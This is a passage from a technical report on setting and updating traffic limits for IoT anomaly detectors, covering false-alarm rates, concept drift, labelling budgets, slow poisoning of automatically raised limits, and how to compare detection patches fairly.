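Some practitioners accept the false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate. They still preferred having analysts sift through the alerts over risking missed attacks. That is reasonable if there are enough analysts, but less so as the alerts exceed what they can review.

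### Setting the limit above or below the maximum

An operator can set the limit below the recorded maximum, at a quantile of the benign readings, which admits less attack traffic but flags more benign traffic. Adding a margin above the maximum has the opposite effect.

The bound extends easily to quantiles. A new reading exceeds the $j$-th largest of $n$ past readings only if it ranks among the top $j$ of all $n+1$, so the chance is at most $j/(n+1)$. Take a made-up camera that normally sends 50 packets a minute and reached 600 once in two weeks of training data:

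| Limit on outgoing packets | Packets a minute | Benign excesses a day, at most | Room for attack packets in a normal minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum plus 50% | 900 | 0.07 | 850 |
| Maximum | 600 | 0.07 | 550 |
| 99.9% quantile | 420 | 1.5 | 370 |
| 99% quantile | 300 | 14.4 | 250 |

Moving from the maximum to the 99.9% quantile cuts the attacker's room by a third and adds about 1.4 excesses a day. Moving from the maximum to the 99% quantile cuts it by a little more than half but adds about 14 a day, so the smaller step removes more room per extra excess.

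The bound is the same with and without the margin because two weeks of data are not enough to establish how large the camera's rarest bursts get. The margin may prevent nearly all excesses or almost none, depending on the size of those bursts. An operator has to judge that size from longer records or knowledge of the device.

The choice also depends on how many devices the operator manages. An operator with a hundred thousand cameras may need the lower limit, but would also have a hundred thousand times as many false alarms as an operator with one.

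### When past traffic is a poor guide

Real traffic is rarely exchangeable. Neighbouring minutes resemble each other, so 20,160 minutes contain much less information than 20,160 independent readings. Suppose the camera's heaviest traffic comes from a 30-minute upload every night. Two weeks of data contain only 14 uploads, so the chance that the next one is larger than all of them is at most 1/15. If that whole upload runs above the limit, this one feature exceeds its limit for an average of up to two minutes a day, 28 times the earlier bound of 0.07.

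Short training periods also miss rare events. If a device downloads an update once every 30 days, a two-week training period has about an even chance of missing it. The first download after training may then exceed every limit, even though it is normal for the device.

Firmware updates and new uses cause longer-lasting false alarms because they change a device's normal traffic. If new firmware makes a camera send video in larger bursts, the old limit may flag every burst until somebody changes the limit. The same can happen when a household starts using a smart speaker for calls. In the thesis *Managing Networked IoT Assets*, Pashamokhtari analysed over six million traffic records from 12 homes and found that traffic varied both over time within a home and between homes, so a limit learned in a laboratory or in one home may not fit another home.

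### Two years without an update

The best measurement of this problem comes from *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *AdIoTack*. Azizi, Okui and colleagues trained a random forest on three months of traffic from 21 types of IoT device, then ran it without updates on traffic from the next two years, 2022 and 2023. The forest's performance started to decline around mid-2022 and partly recovered in late 2023. Six device types stayed easy to recognise throughout, eleven became harder, and four became harder and then recovered.

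The researchers also built a detector from the ranges of 22 features. For each device type and feature, it estimates how common each value was in training and marks the rarest values as unusual, up to a total probability of ε. Here ε is a share of benign values, not a perturbation radius. The detector compares an input with the ranges for the device type the forest predicts, and flags the input if any feature is unusual. The detector resembles an upper-limit patch with one set of limits per device type, except that it also flags values that are too low or fall in a gap between common values.

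They measured how much traffic the detector flagged over the two years, with its ranges left unchanged:

| ε | Misclassified traffic flagged | Correctly classified traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 65% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 74% |

At ε = 0.01, the detector flagged 29% of correctly classified traffic in the first six months and an average of 51% over the full two years. Much of this traffic had changed in ways that did not cause misclassifications. For example, a JVCKENWOOD home hub developed new traffic patterns that the forest still classified correctly.

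With 22 features and ε = 0.001, the detector should flag at most about 2.2% of traffic if that traffic resembles the training data, but it flagged 42%. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced the share of correct traffic flagged by only nine percentage points, which suggests that loosening the ranges does little when the detector's estimates of normal traffic are out of date. Drift may not explain all of the excess, because the researchers smoothed their estimates very little, which can leave ordinary values in apparent gaps.

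These percentages do not measure the cost of upper limits, which ignore low values and gaps. The traffic also contained no evasion attacks, so the "misclassified traffic" column measures errors caused by ordinary change. Still, an operator who sets limits once and leaves them for two years should probably expect many more false alarms than the exchangeable bound allows.

### Updating the limits

The forest itself also needs updates. When Azizi and colleagues labelled all new traffic and retrained every week, they removed nearly all the decline, but this took about 33,000 new labels a week. They then compared cheaper ways to choose what to label, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a device's traffic that the forest finds with the share of its identifications that are right:

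| Traffic labelled | Share labelled | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the detector flagged | 2.66% | 0.917 |
| Random sample, at a rate set by the detector | 10.15% | 0.965 |
| Random sample, fixed rate | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Random sample, rate set by the detector, with a cap | 0.083% | 0.893 |

The flagged traffic covered only some of the new behaviour, so a forest trained on it kept making errors on the rest. The random sample covered more, but it also used nearly four times as many labels. In the last two rows, even one label per thousand records kept the forest usable.

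The data needed to correct an upper limit depends on whether the limit is a maximum or a quantile. Only a reading above the maximum can raise it, so an operator correcting a maximum should inspect the flagged minutes. A quantile depends on how common ordinary readings are, so estimating it requires a random sample. Retraining the forest changes its leaves, so limits for individual leaves have to be recomputed, but limits for whole devices can stay.

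Someone also has to decide whether higher traffic is legitimate. *IoT Firmware Version Identification Using Transfer Learning with Twin Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a procedure for this:

1. When a device's traffic changes, check whether its manufacturer has released new firmware.
2. If so, assume the device has updated and retrain the model on the new traffic.
3. If not, have a person inspect the device and its traffic.
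4. Disable the device if it is compromised. Otherwise, retrain the model.

*Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes Using Abductive Reasoning* (2024) suggests retraining when the user reports an update, or when a series of anomalies breaks none of the home's security requirements. An attacker could exploit either trigger by waiting for a firmware release or by keeping each anomaly too mild to break a requirement. The system would then learn the attack traffic as normal.

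Automatic updates are also open to a slower attack. If the operator resets a limit every week to 20% above the largest accepted reading, an attacker can raise it by keeping traffic just below the limit. A limit of 600 packets would rise to 720 after one week, 864 after two, and about 3,700 after ten, though no single week's increase looks large. This is a form of poisoning, which Pashamokhtari and colleagues mention but do not study.

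Without the margin, accepted traffic could never raise the limit, because the system would already have excluded every higher reading, but the limit also couldn't follow legitimate growth. The operator can instead cap the total increase since the last human check, or compare the device with others of the same model. A firmware update should raise traffic in many homes at about the same time, and an attacker would have to control many homes to imitate that.

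Even without an attacker, pressure to reduce alarms also pushes limits up. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports a similar pattern in detection rule sets, where exceptions made to suppress false positives accumulate and persist. If each raised limit had an expiry date, somebody would have to justify it again.

### Comparing patches on equal terms

Any patch with an adjustable threshold can detect more attacks if the tester accepts more false alarms. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tuned the thresholds of OC-score and Iceman separately for each dataset. On the Hyundai vehicle data, OC-score caught 96% of attacks with a false-positive rate that rounds to zero, and Iceman caught all of them with a rate of 2%. On the IoT data, OC-score caught 97% with a rate of 3%, and Iceman caught 99% with a rate of 4%. Iceman's higher detection rates may reflect a better method or just a more sensitive setting.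 The false-positive rates also come from a mixture of altered and unaltered records, so they do not show the rate on ordinary traffic alone.

A fair comparison would hold four things fixed:

- **Data.** Every patch starts from the same trained forest and the same training records. The benign test records come from a later period, long enough to include some drift.
- **Attacker.** Every patch faces the same allowed changes. Upper limits and relabelling address different attackers, so each attacker needs a separate comparison.
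- **Benign cost.** The tester adjusts every patch on separate benign data until the same share of inputs is flagged or unanswered, then compares detection rates. Wrong device labels need their own column.
- **Adaptive attack.** The tester searches each patched model afresh, with the same computing budget. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's attacks targeted the unprotected forests, so they do not meet this condition.

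An evaluation that reports AUC still needs to fix the false-positive rate. A detector that catches no attacks at false-positive rates below 3% and all of them at higher rates has an AUC of 0.97. At one decision a minute, a 3% rate means 43 false alarms per device per day. An operator who could tolerate only one or two a day would have to run the detector at a lower rate, where it catches no attacks.

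The benign test set also has to be large enough to measure the chosen false-positive rate. The OC-score experiments used 2,000 unaltered examples in each fold, so a rate of 0.1% is only two examples. If a patch flags none of 2,000 independent benign inputs, its true rate could be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, or about two alarms per device per day. The uncertainty is greater when minutes of traffic are correlated, and a tester would need weeks of records from many devices to tell a rate of 0.09% from one of 0.14%.
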